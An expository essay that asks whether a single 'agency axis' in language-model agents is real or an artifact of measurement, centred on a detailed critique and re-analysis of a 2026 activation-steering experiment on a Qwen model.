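# Is a general agency factor in AI behaviour real or a measurement artifact?

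## What a general agency factor would be

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets it act by searching the web, running code, editing files, or stopping to ask the user a question. Agents differ in how much they do without checking with the user, and a single agent can vary considerably with its instructions. A general agency factor would be one dimension behind most of that variation, running from deferring to the user to acting independently. Yap (2026) gave the idea concrete form in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, which tried to control five traits of one model and reported that all five interventions mainly moved this one dimension, the agency axis.

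Suppose that when a model starts asking fewer questions, it also calls more tools, takes more risks and keeps going longer after a failure. A developer who reduces an agent's questions because users find them tiresome would then get more risk-taking too. But the pattern alone would not establish a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. It could be an artifact, produced by the way someone measured the behaviour. For example, two scores can rise together simply because the same event counts towards both.

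A general agency factor would have to recur across situations, which is a demanding condition. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, a 2026 study, replaced the task description with a row of x's in a simulated household, science laboratory and web shop, and recorded whether models asked what the task was or carried on. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on in 81.3% of its responses in the household and 94.6% in the shop, but in only 36.7% in the laboratory. A tester would have judged the model rash from the shop alone but fairly careful from the laboratory alone. There may still be a disposition behind these results, for instance if models kept the same rank order in all three environments, but no single environment could reveal it.

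### What "agency" covers

Computer science has no settled definition of agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tied it to four characteristics: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world directly, behaving as if built for a particular objective, and planning over long periods. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four different characteristics: persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of traits in downloadable models, lists nine agentic traits, including resourceful, curious, collaborative and ethical.

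A study that includes collaboration and ethics is a harder test of a general factor than one whose traits are all variations on asking or acting, because those two have no obvious place on a scale from deferring to acting alone. A single trait name can also cover several different properties. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) splits persistence into six kinds, including keeping a conversation in memory, resuming a paused task, and retaining permission to act after the original exchange has ended, and an agent could have plenty of one kind and none of another.

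Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a split into three dimensions, which they offer as a starting point:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision patterns from task to task, whatever the task at hand requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions where it might have asked for clarification.
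- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal past obstacles, changing strategy when the first attempt fails.

Boddy and Joseph distinguish all three dimensions from intelligence, and complain that agent benchmarks, which mostly count completed tasks, mix agency with intelligence. Their proposal also assumes that the three dimensions can vary separately. For example, they suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence. A strong general factor would make that combination hard to reach, because lowering independence would also lower persistence. Yap's axis of asking versus acting is closest to independent operation, so even a solid result about it might apply to only one of Boddy and Joseph's three dimensions of agency.

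### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two measures rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion to the other's rise. Five traits form ten pairs and so have ten correlations, and researchers usually want a shorter summary.

The first principal component is one such summary. It is the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variance, the standard measure of how widely scores spread. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, illustrates it with ten attributes of car models. Price, engine size, weight, length and most of the others have positive weights in the first component, and gas mileage has a negative one, so the component amounts to the size of the car. A measure's loading is the strength of its relation to a component or factor. Tool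 use and risk-taking would load positively on a general agency factor, and deference would load negatively.

Every data set has a first principal component. A general factor is a stronger finding because all or nearly all of the measured traits must load on it.

How large should the first component be? Put each trait on a common scale with variance 1, so that *k* traits have a total variance of *k*, and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive value *r*. No trait then deserves more weight than another. The squared weights have to add up to 1 (otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by choosing bigger weights), so each weight is 1/√*k*. The variance of the weighted sum comes to 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, and its share of the total is

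(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For five traits at *r* = 0.3 this gives 2.2/5, or 44%. Each of the four remaining components holds 14%, and every trait loads on the first at about 0.66. The first component looks dominant even though the correlations are modest, with each trait accounting for only 9% of the variance in any other. If the five traits were uncorrelated, the first component would still hold 20%.

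The share also depends on how many traits the researcher includes. Twenty traits at the same *r* = 0.3 give 33.5%. Factor analysis, a related technique that excludes the variance unique to each trait, would give 30% for the general factor in both cases. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of traits and the method.

### Why the size of a component leaves its cause open

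Shalizi's argument about *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests, also applies to AI behaviour because it is mathematical. Whenever all the correlations in a set are positive, a general factor follows algebraically, and it tends to be large. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five variables a thousand times, with no causal structure behind them, and the best single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

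A second simulation, based on a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s, gives a stronger reason not to infer a cause from a factor. Shalizi simulated 2,766 statistically independent abilities and 11 tests, each of which added up a few hundred of them. Some abilities counted towards several tests, though only three counted towards all 11. In one run with a thousand simulated people, one factor described 48% of the variance in the scores, and the data passed a standard statistical check for having a single factor. Over a thousand runs, one factor described 29% of the variance on average. Nothing in the simulation corresponded to this factor, and the tests correlated because they drew on overlapping sets of abilities.

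An agent's scores could easily arise in the same way. Whether a model asks a question may depend on many factors, such as how it reads the instructions, how familiar the tools look and how its training rewarded brevity. Many of these factors also affect whether it runs code.

*The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) reports that nineteen body measurements of United States Air Force personnel yield a general factor of size, with much the same structure as the general factor in ability tests. But size is a sum of arm length, chest, weight and the other measurements, so it does not cause arm length. Revelle also cites the possibility that a general factor can arise from separate processes that grow together. This seems quite plausible for language models. Training that rewards finished tasks could discourage questions and encourage tool use through separate mechanisms,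 and the two habits would then correlate without a common source inside the model.

Shalizi says explicitly that none of this disproves a common cause. Finding a general factor is not evidence that a common cause exists, but one may still exist.

### One model moved, many models compared

The rows of a data table can be different models, or they can be runs of one model under different prompts, personas or steering. The first kind of table records between-model variation and the second within-model variation, and the two can have quite different structures. Take three invented models, each run once with a prompt to check with the user and once with a prompt to work alone:

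| Model | Prompt to check | Prompt to work alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 questions, 2 tool calls | 1 question, 4 tool calls | 2 questions, 3 tool calls |
| B | 5 questions, 4 tool calls | 3 questions, 6 tool calls | 4 questions, 5 tool calls |
| C | 7 questions, 6 tool calls | 5 questions, 8 tool calls | 6 questions, 7 tool calls |

Within each model, two fewer questions go with two more tool calls, as an agency axis would predict. Across the model averages, the relation reverses. Models that ask more questions also use more tools, and the dimension that separates them looks more like thoroughness. An analysis of the averages alone would therefore find a perfect first component but no sign of an agency axis. Steering model B would reveal the axis, but not how B differs from C.

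Psychologists know that a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within one person. In an example from *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* (Naefgen and Gaschler, 2022), good typists are both faster and more accurate than bad ones, yet any given typist makes more errors when typing faster. The number of dimensions can also differ. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of people who each vary over time along two, three or four dimensions, where a one-factor model can still fit a comparison across those people. Sometimes the two levels agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (2020) gives the example of height and weight, where taller people tend to be heavier and a growing child gains both. Researchers have to check for this agreement in each case.

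Naefgen and Gaschler also suggest how to interpret within-person correlations. A positive correlation suggests a common factor that helps or hinders both activities, and a negative one suggests that the two compete for a fixed resource. An agent with a limited number of turns has such a resource, since a turn used to ask a question cannot be used to call a tool. A negative correlation between questions and tool calls might therefore reflect only the limit on turns.

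The size of prompt effects relative to differences between models varies with the measure. *EigenBench* (2025), in which language models judge one another's answers against a stated set of values, tested five models under five persona prompts, such as utilitarian, taoist and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%. These scores concern values rather than agency, but they are a reason to be wary of treating a model's behaviour under one prompt as characteristic of the model.

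### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Some of the evidence comes from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of these numbers. In the model that Yap steered, the list has 2,048 entries, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

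To find a direction for a trait, researchers write contrastive pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in that one trait. For example, one prompt might tell the model to settle details alone and the other to confirm each detail with the user. The researchers run the model on both prompts and compare the activations. The result depends on how well the pairs isolate the trait. If the work-alone prompts also sound more confident, the direction will partly reflect confidence.

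A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, or of features computed from them. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts which kind of prompt the model has just processed. A good fit shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the information influences what the model does next.

Steering tests whether a direction *v* in a model's activations influences its behaviour. Researchers multiply *v* by a chosen strength *α* and add the result to the activations *x* while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + *αv*. If behaviour changes, *v* works as a steering vector. Boddy and Joseph's 2025 paper proposes combining probes and steering into "agency sliders", one for each of their three dimensions. In each slider, one probe reads the current level, another supplies the direction, and a controller adjusts *α* until the reading reaches its target. The paper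 does not test the sliders.

### Four things "real" can mean

People who call an agency factor real may be claiming that models that ask less also act more, across many tasks and under more than one way of counting. This behavioural claim is the most modest one, and it is useful in practice because a developer can use it to predict side effects without a theory of what happens inside the model.

If a general agency factor is a single direction in the activations, the directions for autonomy, persistence, risk-taking and so on must point largely the same way. Behaviours can vary together without that, and Yap's five steering vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. Finding a shared direction would also not be enough to explain behaviour, because a probe can find a direction that has no influence on it.

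A single common cause would be something in the model that drives all the traits, so that they would stop correlating if it were held constant. It need not be a single direction, because many directions could feed into one later choice between asking and acting. Steering is better evidence than any correlation on whether such a cause exists, but an intervention that shifts five behaviours may be affecting several separate mechanisms at once. Alcohol, for example, slurs speech, slows reactions and loosens judgement, though these are not one faculty.

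The last possible claim is that models differ in their level of agency, and that these differences persist across prompts and tasks. *Machine individuality* (2026) describes the evidence that models differ in stable, measurable ways as "surprisingly weak". However, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a dominant dimension among 50 models that answered 45 questionnaires, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that models differ in how planful and how deliberate their recorded work is. Whether any of these dimensions is agency is a separate question. This claim could also be false even if the other three are true. If every developer trained its models to the same balance between asking and acting, each model might contain an agency axis, but a comparison of fifty models would not reveal one.

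## The steering experiment that found one agency axis

Yap, an independent researcher, ran the experiment on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Yap planned to find a direction in the model's activations for each of five traits (autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference), steer the model along each direction in turn, and check whether only the intended trait changed. Yap summarised the outcome in the paper's subtitle, "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits".

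One detail of the model's design matters for a later result. Ten of its 40 layers are ordinary attention layers, which can look back at every earlier token. The other thirty are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size, the recurrent state, and update it with each new token. (The model is also a mixture of experts, so only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for any one token.)

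### From prompts to steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's activations into features. Its encoder turns the 2,048 numbers at one layer into a much longer list, here 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and sets all but a few of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original 2,048 numbers from the remaining few. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will represent something recognisable. Some do, such as a feature for Chinese text in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes another set of autoencoders for Qwen models. That feature was highly active when a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing it brought the answer back into English.

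Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders at layers 6 to 35 on 200 million tokens of ordinary chats and synthetic tool-use conversations. The autoencoders in the second half of the model kept 64 of their 16,384 features active for each token.

The next step used 1,520 contrastive pairs, about 300 per trait, each made up of a high-trait and a low-trait prompt. Yap ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activations at the last token, and converted them into features. Each feature's score was the difference between its average activation on high-trait and low-trait prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For each trait, Yap then used only the features from the autoencoder with the highest average absolute score, so the five vectors come from four different layers.

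A linear probe then learned to tell the high-trait prompts from the low-trait ones. It was a ridge regression, which chooses weights *w* to minimise

‖*Xw* − *y*‖² + *λ*‖*w*‖²,

where each row of *X* holds the features for one prompt, *y* is 1 for high-trait prompts and 0 for low-trait ones, and *λ* sets a penalty on large weights. Some penalty is essential here, because 16,384 features could fit about 600 labels perfectly by accident. The probe's R² is the share of variance in the labels that it predicts for pairs outside its training data.

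The probe's weights refer to features, but steering requires a direction in the model's own 2,048-dimensional space. The decoder provides the translation:

v = W_decᵀ w_probe.

The formula adds up the features' directions in the decoder matrix W_dec, each weighted by the probe. If the probe gave a weight of 2 to one feature, −1 to another and 0 to the rest, *v* would be twice the first feature's direction minus the second's. Yap steered with a vector in the original space, which can have any strength, rather than changing the features themselves. Boosting a weak feature might do nothing, because the autoencoder discards every feature outside the top 64.

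### Fifty scenarios and five counts

Yap tested the vectors in 50 agent scenarios across four task domains. The model could use five tools: ask_user, web_search, code_execute, file_read and file_write. The tools returned prepared responses instead of live results, and each run lasted at most five turns. Each scenario ran once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The steered conditions varied the vector, the multiplier *α*, and whether steering applied while the model processed the prompt, while it generated its output, or throughout.

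Five proxy metrics, one per trait, summarised each run:

| Trait | What the high-trait prompts should bring out | Proxy metric |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | deciding independently, initiating action, avoiding requests for permission | 1 if the run contains no ask_user call, otherwise 0 |
| Tool-use eagerness | reaching for tools, gathering information proactively, using varied tools | number of calls to tools other than ask_user |
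| Persistence | retrying, varying the strategy, reluctance to escalate | number of agent turns |
| Risk calibration | novel approaches, expanding the scope, tolerating uncertainty | fraction of tool calls that are code_execute or file_write |
| Deference | taking instructions literally, avoiding challenges, holding back suggestions | 1 if the run contains any ask_user call, otherwise 0 |

The deference metric is just 1 minus the autonomy metric. It also doesn't closely match what the deference prompts describe. A model that takes instructions more literally and offers fewer suggestions might well ask fewer questions, which would lower its deference score.

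Without steering, the model made 67 tool calls in 50 scenarios, of which 52 (78%) were questions to the user and 15 were web searches. It never ran code or wrote a file, and in 38% of the scenarios it called no tool. Every steered condition is compared with these same 50 runs, so if the model happened to ask unusually many questions in them, all five vectors would appear to reduce asking.

### What each vector did

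The main outcomes were the number of questions and the number of proactive calls, meaning calls to any tool except ask_user. Yap reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The autonomy vector at multiplier 2 cut questions from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12. The standard deviations were 1.65 and 0.33, which pool to about 1.2, so *d* is about −0.77, slightly smaller in size than the 0.8 that conventionally counts as a large effect. Proactive calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario, a *d* of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43).

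The best condition for each trait looked like this:

| Vector | Layer | Probe R² | Best condition | Questions (*d*) | Proactive calls (*d*) | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.865 | throughout, *α* = 3 | −0.87 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Tool use | 21 | 0.792 | throughout, *α* = 3 | −0.60 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 15 | 0.737 | prompt only, *α* = 2 | −0.58 | +0.80 | 46% |
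| Persistence | 23 | 0.561 | throughout, *α* = 1 | −0.45 | +0.28 | 40% |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 0.795 | none named | −0.51 | 0.00 | 70% |

Some of 35 comparisons would look significant by chance, so Yap required a p-value below 0.0014, which is 0.05 divided by 35. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors reduced questions significantly by this standard, but the persistence vector did not (p = 0.056). Yap classes the persistence and risk-calibration vectors as failures because they suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

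At multiplier 3, the tool-use vector raised proactive calls from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario, far more than the autonomy vector did, but *d* was only 0.39. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 13 calls between runs. Given that spread and a total of 200 proactive calls, at least one run must have made about 45 or more within five turns. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical run, and a few runaway loops probably account for much of the increase.

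### The cross-trait matrix

The evidence for one axis comes from scoring every vector on all five metrics. Each cell below is the effect of one vector on one metric at multiplier 2, with steering applied throughout. The specificity ratio in the last column is a vector's effect on its own metric divided by its largest effect on any other metric, ignoring signs.

| Vector | Autonomy | Deference | Risk | Tool use | Persistence | Specificity ratio |
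|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | −0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Deference | 0.52 | **−0.52** | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | −1.29 | **0.40** | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.45 | **0.62** | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 | **−0.52** | 0.40 |

None of the ratios exceeds 1, whereas they would be well above 1 and the bold diagonal would stand out if the five vectors controlled five separate traits. Every vector raised the autonomy score, lowered the deference score, and raised the tool-use and risk scores at least slightly. Yap concludes that all five act on one shared disposition, the agency axis.

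The ratio ignores signs, so it doesn't show that two vectors moved their own metrics the wrong way. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns, and the deference vector made the model ask less. Each should have had the opposite effect if it concerned the same trait as its metric. The deference result could mean that a single disposition overrides a vector's intended effect. It could equally mean that literal instruction-following, which the prompts should have brought out, has little to do with asking questions.

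The persistence and risk vectors, the two that failed, also have the largest effects on autonomy in the matrix. A run in which the model calls no tool counts as fully autonomous. This scoring rule and the overlap between metrics may explain part of the axis, but how much is a question for a separate re-analysis.

The five vectors also differed in strength. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.58 and the deference vector 28.54, so at the same multiplier the deference vector moved the activations nearly three times as far. Matching the vectors for strength before steering would give a fairer matrix.

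### Different tools and different doses

The three successful vectors led the model to quite different actions:

| Condition | Questions | Web searches | Code execution | File reading or writing | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy, *α* = 2 | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use, *α* = 3 | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference, *α* = 2, prompt only | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

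Yap regards these differences as secondary to the shared shift from asking to acting, but they might matter more to a developer. An agent that runs code can damage something, while one that repeatedly searches the web mostly wastes money. Some of the differences may come from the multiplier and timing, which varied between conditions along with the vector.

The vectors also responded differently to larger multipliers. With the autonomy vector, proactive calls rose to about two per scenario at multipliers 2 and 3, then fell to zero at 5, where the model stopped calling tools altogether. Yap describes this as a smooth inverted U. With the tool-use vector, the model called no tool in 58% of scenarios at multiplier 2, up from 38% without steering, but at multiplier 3 that share fell to 26% and the burst of web searches began. Larger multipliers on the persistence and risk vectors only suppressed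 behaviour. Neither the probe's R², the vector's length, the layer nor the type of autoencoder predicted which pattern a vector would follow.

The result at multiplier 1 of the autonomy vector is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with a single ask-or-act axis. Proactive calls rose from 0.30 to 0.88 per scenario, but questions also rose, from 1.04 to 1.46. The rise in questions was not significant (p = 0.21) and may be noise. If it is real, weak steering made the model use all its tools more, including the one for asking, and only stronger steering made it ask the user less.

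### Nearly orthogonal vectors

The five steering vectors are nearly orthogonal. The largest cosine similarity between any two is 0.086, for autonomy and risk calibration. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so these two vectors may overlap slightly, but the overlap accounts for less than 1% of either vector's squared length. Yap infers that several distinct perturbations lead to the same behaviour.

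The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Yap acknowledges, because a direction at layer 15 need not mean the same thing at layer 23. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine similarity is −0.065.

Near-orthogonal vectors are also compatible with a single decision inside the model. A later layer could decide between asking and acting by reading one direction *u*. Five vectors at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *u*. Each would then push the decision the same way if added with a large enough multiplier. The geometry is therefore evidence against the five vectors being versions of one direction, but it doesn't show whether they all influence behaviour through one.

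### A direction that predicts but does not steer

The risk-calibration and tool-use vectors are easy to compare because they come from the same autoencoder and their probes were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering with the tool-use vector produced new actions, while steering with the risk vector mostly stopped the model from doing anything, with no tool call in 70% of runs. Yap concludes that the risk direction is epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies cautious or bold behaviour without helping to cause it.

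Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert", but that is too strong for a vector that suppressed so much. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the summary gives the vector's best effect on proactive calls as 0.00 and the matrix gives +0.26 for the same count. The narrower claim that a direction can predict a label well and still fail to redirect behaviour does hold up. One possible reason for the failure is that the probe learned the prompts' wording. The prompts came from a small set of templates, and if the bold ones shared phrases, a probe could score well by detecting those.

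Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found a similar gap in another model, Llama-3.1-70B. They had the model write a heading before each step, such as one for reasoning or one for code, and looked at the activations where each heading begins. A linear probe separated the two kinds of heading almost perfectly. But steering with the probe's direction left the model making 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, while steering with the difference between average activations cut this to 0.235. Yap did not test vectors of the second kind, so one might have steered risk even though the probe's direction did not.

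### Steering only while the model generates

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates output one token at a time. Yap tested whether the autonomy vector worked if steering began only at generation. Questions fell from 1.04 per scenario to 0.80 at multiplier 1 and 0.74 at multiplier 2, but neither change was significant (p = 0.67 and 0.36). Proactive calls barely changed at multiplier 2. Steering only during prefill reduced questions (*d* = −0.64) and increased proactive calls (*d* = +0.61).

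Yap takes this to show that the model commits to asking or acting during prefill, and that the recurrent state then carries the decision forward. The mechanism is plausible. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which adjusts Gated DeltaNet layers for a different purpose, explains that changes made during prefill alter the final recurrent state, from which generation starts.

The experiment does not rule out an effect of generation-only steering, though. With 50 runs per condition, a *d* of −0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +0.2, which includes a moderate reduction in questions. Steering throughout also produced more proactive calls per scenario than steering during prefill alone (2.10 against 1.16), so steering during generation may add to the effect of prefill steering.

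The result also probably does not depend on recurrence. The model computes its first output token from the last position of the prompt, which is part of prefill, so steering only during generation misses that position. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether that first token opens a tool call or an ordinary reply. They took prompts that drew a text reply and replaced the activations at the last prompt position with those from a matched prompt that drew a tool call. At the right layer, this produced a tool call on 93.5% to 100% of prompts in each of seven models, five of which do not have the hybrid design. An early decision could therefore be common among language models. However, the study's main model made the choice right at the start of its output, and an agent that writes out some reasoning first could decide later.

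### Yap's interpretation and its limits

In the discussion, Yap describes the model's agentic behaviour as organised around one decision, whether to ask or to act, with the choice of tool secondary. Yap compares this to the general factor of personality, which the psychologist Janek Musek proposed in 2007 as a single factor above the five broad personality traits. The analogy is loose, because Musek's factor summarises how people differ from each other, while Yap's axis summarises how one model changes when it is steered.

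Yap is more cautious in the body of the paper than in its subtitle, and leaves open whether the axis reflects a bottleneck inside the model or an artifact of the metrics, which all come from records of the same tool-using runs. Yap argues against an artifact because only autonomy and deference are opposites by definition, while the tool-use and risk metrics are "constructed from independent counts" and follow the same pattern. Yap accepts that five coarse metrics could miss real differences between traits. A language model scoring the runs on all fifteen sub-behaviours might find them, but no one has checked such a judge against human ratings for this task.

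Yap lists other limits. All the results come from one model, and 50 scenarios per condition are enough to detect large effects but not medium ones, so persistence may have failed for lack of data. Yap also did not examine which inputs most strongly activate the features behind each vector. The only evidence of what a vector represents is therefore the prompts that produced it, and the deference result is a reason not to rely on those.

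### Follow-up work

The experiment would be easy to repeat, because Yap released the code, the autoencoders and the steering vectors, and the 1,800 runs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated it on this model or any other, but two studies of tool use in other models are relevant to interpreting the results.

A big enough push in any direction might disrupt a model, and steering with random vectors of matched length would test for this. Yap reports no such test, but Gong and colleagues ran one. For each model, they computed a "tool-call vector" by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that triggered a tool call and matched prompts that did not. When the request only implied a need for a tool, subtracting this vector stopped most tool calls in six of the seven models. At one and a half times the usual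 strength, random vectors also stopped some calls, from 5.4% in one model to 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller relative of Yap's model with the same hybrid design. Starting a call was harder, and random vectors of normal strength never did so in customer-service conversations where the model was about to reply in text, although they did on 18.7% of prompts in one coding test.

This makes some of Yap's results more convincing than others. Asking the user a question is itself a tool call in that experiment, so steering in a random direction might also reduce questions, and the suppression by the persistence and risk vectors could be mere disruption. Disruption is much less likely to explain the effect of the autonomy vector, which made a model that had never run code do so 53 times.

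Chen and colleagues test asking versus acting more directly, because they built separate vectors for code, search and questions to the user in five models. The vector for questions was the least similar to the other two in every model, as expected if asking the user is a different kind of decision from calling a search engine. However, suppressing questions did not make the models act more. On tasks where the request lacked details, average tool calls fell in all five models, for example from 3.77 to 1.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. If asking and acting were opposite ends of one axis, other tool calls should have risen to offset at least part of the drop. But only the user could supply the missing details in these tasks, so the models had little reason to search or run code instead.

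## Whether the scoring of that experiment produced the axis

Yap's case for one agency axis depends on five scores, which come largely from three counts per run: questions to the user (*q*), code executions and file writes (*c*), and other tool calls, meaning web searches and file reads (*s*). The published figures are detailed enough to check how much of the axis comes from the way these counts overlap. The calculations below use those figures but are not Yap's.

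### Five scores from three counts

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 if *q* = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deference | 1 if *q* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Tool use | *s* + *c* |
| Risk | *c* / (*q* + *s* + *c*) |
| Persistence | number of turns, at most five |

Since deference is 1 minus autonomy, the cross-trait matrix holds only four columns of information. The tool-use and risk scores aren't independent counts either, although Yap's defence of the axis relies on their independence. Every code execution adds to both, and the number of questions, *q*, is in the denominator of the risk score. A run with three questions and one code execution has a risk score of 0.25, and the same run without the questions has a score of 1.

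This coupling is limited, though, because asking fewer questions can only magnify a rise in risk that began when the model ran code or wrote a file. The unsteered model never did either, so its risk score was presumably 0 throughout and would have stayed there without the questions.

Separately, the zero baseline inflates Cohen's *d*, because its fifty identical zeros shrink the pooled standard deviation. If four of the fifty steered runs made only risky calls and the other 46 made none, *d* would be 0.41. The risk vector's effect on its own score is 0.40, so about four runs could account for the whole effect.

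### The highest possible autonomy score

The persistence and risk vectors both have an effect of 1.29 on autonomy, the largest in the matrix. Two different vectors would be unlikely to have effects this close unless both had reached a ceiling.

Suppose that 23 of the 50 unsteered runs included a question and that no steered run did. The average autonomy score then rises from 0.54 to 1, a difference of 0.46. The standard deviation is √(0.46 × 0.54 × 50/49) = 0.503 without steering and 0 with it, which pool to √(0.503²/2) = 0.356. So

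*d* = 0.46 / 0.356 = 1.29.

Yap does not report the figure of 23, but it is the only whole number that reproduces the entire autonomy column. With 4, 8 and 11 runs still asking under the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, the same formula gives 0.94, 0.68 and 0.52, as published. (One published figure fits badly. The standard deviation of 0.33 questions under autonomy steering suggests six asking runs, not four.)

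No vector could score above 1.29 against this baseline, and a model can reach that score just by going silent. This model went silent at multiplier 5 of the autonomy vector, so its autonomy effect there would be 1.29, higher than the 0.94 at multiplier 2, where it was searching and running code. The score is a poor measure of acting independently because it ranks a model doing nothing above one working alone.

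Combining the inferred numbers of asking runs with the published shares of runs without a tool call gives a better breakdown:

| Condition (steering throughout) | No tool call | Asked the user | Used tools without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19 | 23 | 8 |
| Autonomy, *α* = 2 | 15 | 4 | 31 |
| Autonomy, *α* = 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool use, *α* = 2 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Deference, *α* = 2 | 23 | 11 | 16 |

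The last column is much closer to what "agency" should mean here, and it rises from 8 runs to 31 under the autonomy vector. The rise to 13 under the tool-use vector could easily be chance with 50 runs per condition, and the rise to 16 under the deference vector is borderline. Yap doesn't give the share of silent runs for the persistence and risk vectors at multiplier 2, so their rows can't be filled in.

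The limit of five turns also makes the scores depend on each other, because a turn spent on a question can't be used for anything else. The average unsteered run made 1.34 tool calls, well below the limit, but the questions were concentrated in a few runs. If each turn held at most one question, then 52 questions over 23 runs with the published spread imply that about five or six runs asked a question in every turn. Those runs would have had no turns left for other tools until steering removed some of the questions.

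The persistence score also depends on asking questions. If the model stops asking them and does nothing in their place, the run will usually be shorter and so score as less persistent. This may be the whole reason the persistence and risk vectors lowered persistence by about half a standard deviation.

### The vector that should have raised deference

Yap tested the deference vector at three strengths, each applied either throughout the run or only during prefill. In all six conditions, the number of questions the model asked per scenario fell from 1.04 to between 0 and 0.58. A poorly chosen strength therefore doesn't explain why the effect had the wrong sign.

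Other researchers would have excluded such a vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open-weight models. They accepted a vector only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, and rejected it if it caused a significant shift the wrong way in any set of prompts. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors passed, depending on the model. The deference and persistence vectors would both fail this test because each significantly lowered the score for its own behaviour, so three of the five rows in Yap's matrix would remain.

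Judging by its prompts, the deference vector may have little to do with asking questions. If so, it isn't surprising that its effect on questions had the wrong sign, but that effect also can't be treated as a case where the agency axis overrode an attempt to raise deference.

An axis from deferring to acting should have two directions, but none of the published conditions significantly increased asking. Most of the unsteered model's tool calls were questions, so almost any strong disturbance would reduce questions more than anything else. The five vectors, which all reduce questions, would be stronger evidence for the axis if they could also increase them.

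### Two patterns in the matrix

Removing the duplicate column leaves each vector with a row of four effects, on autonomy, tool use, persistence and risk. Cosine similarity compares the relative sizes and signs of the effects in two rows and ignores their overall strength. If five vectors moved the same axis by different amounts, every pair of rows would have a similarity near 1.

| | Autonomy | Tool use | Deference | Persistence | Risk |
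|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Deference | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Risk | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.999 | 1 |

The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors replaced questions with other actions, while the persistence and risk vectors removed the questions, added few actions and shortened the runs. Counting the question score twice hides some of this difference by raising the similarity between the persistence and autonomy rows from 0.67 to 0.76.

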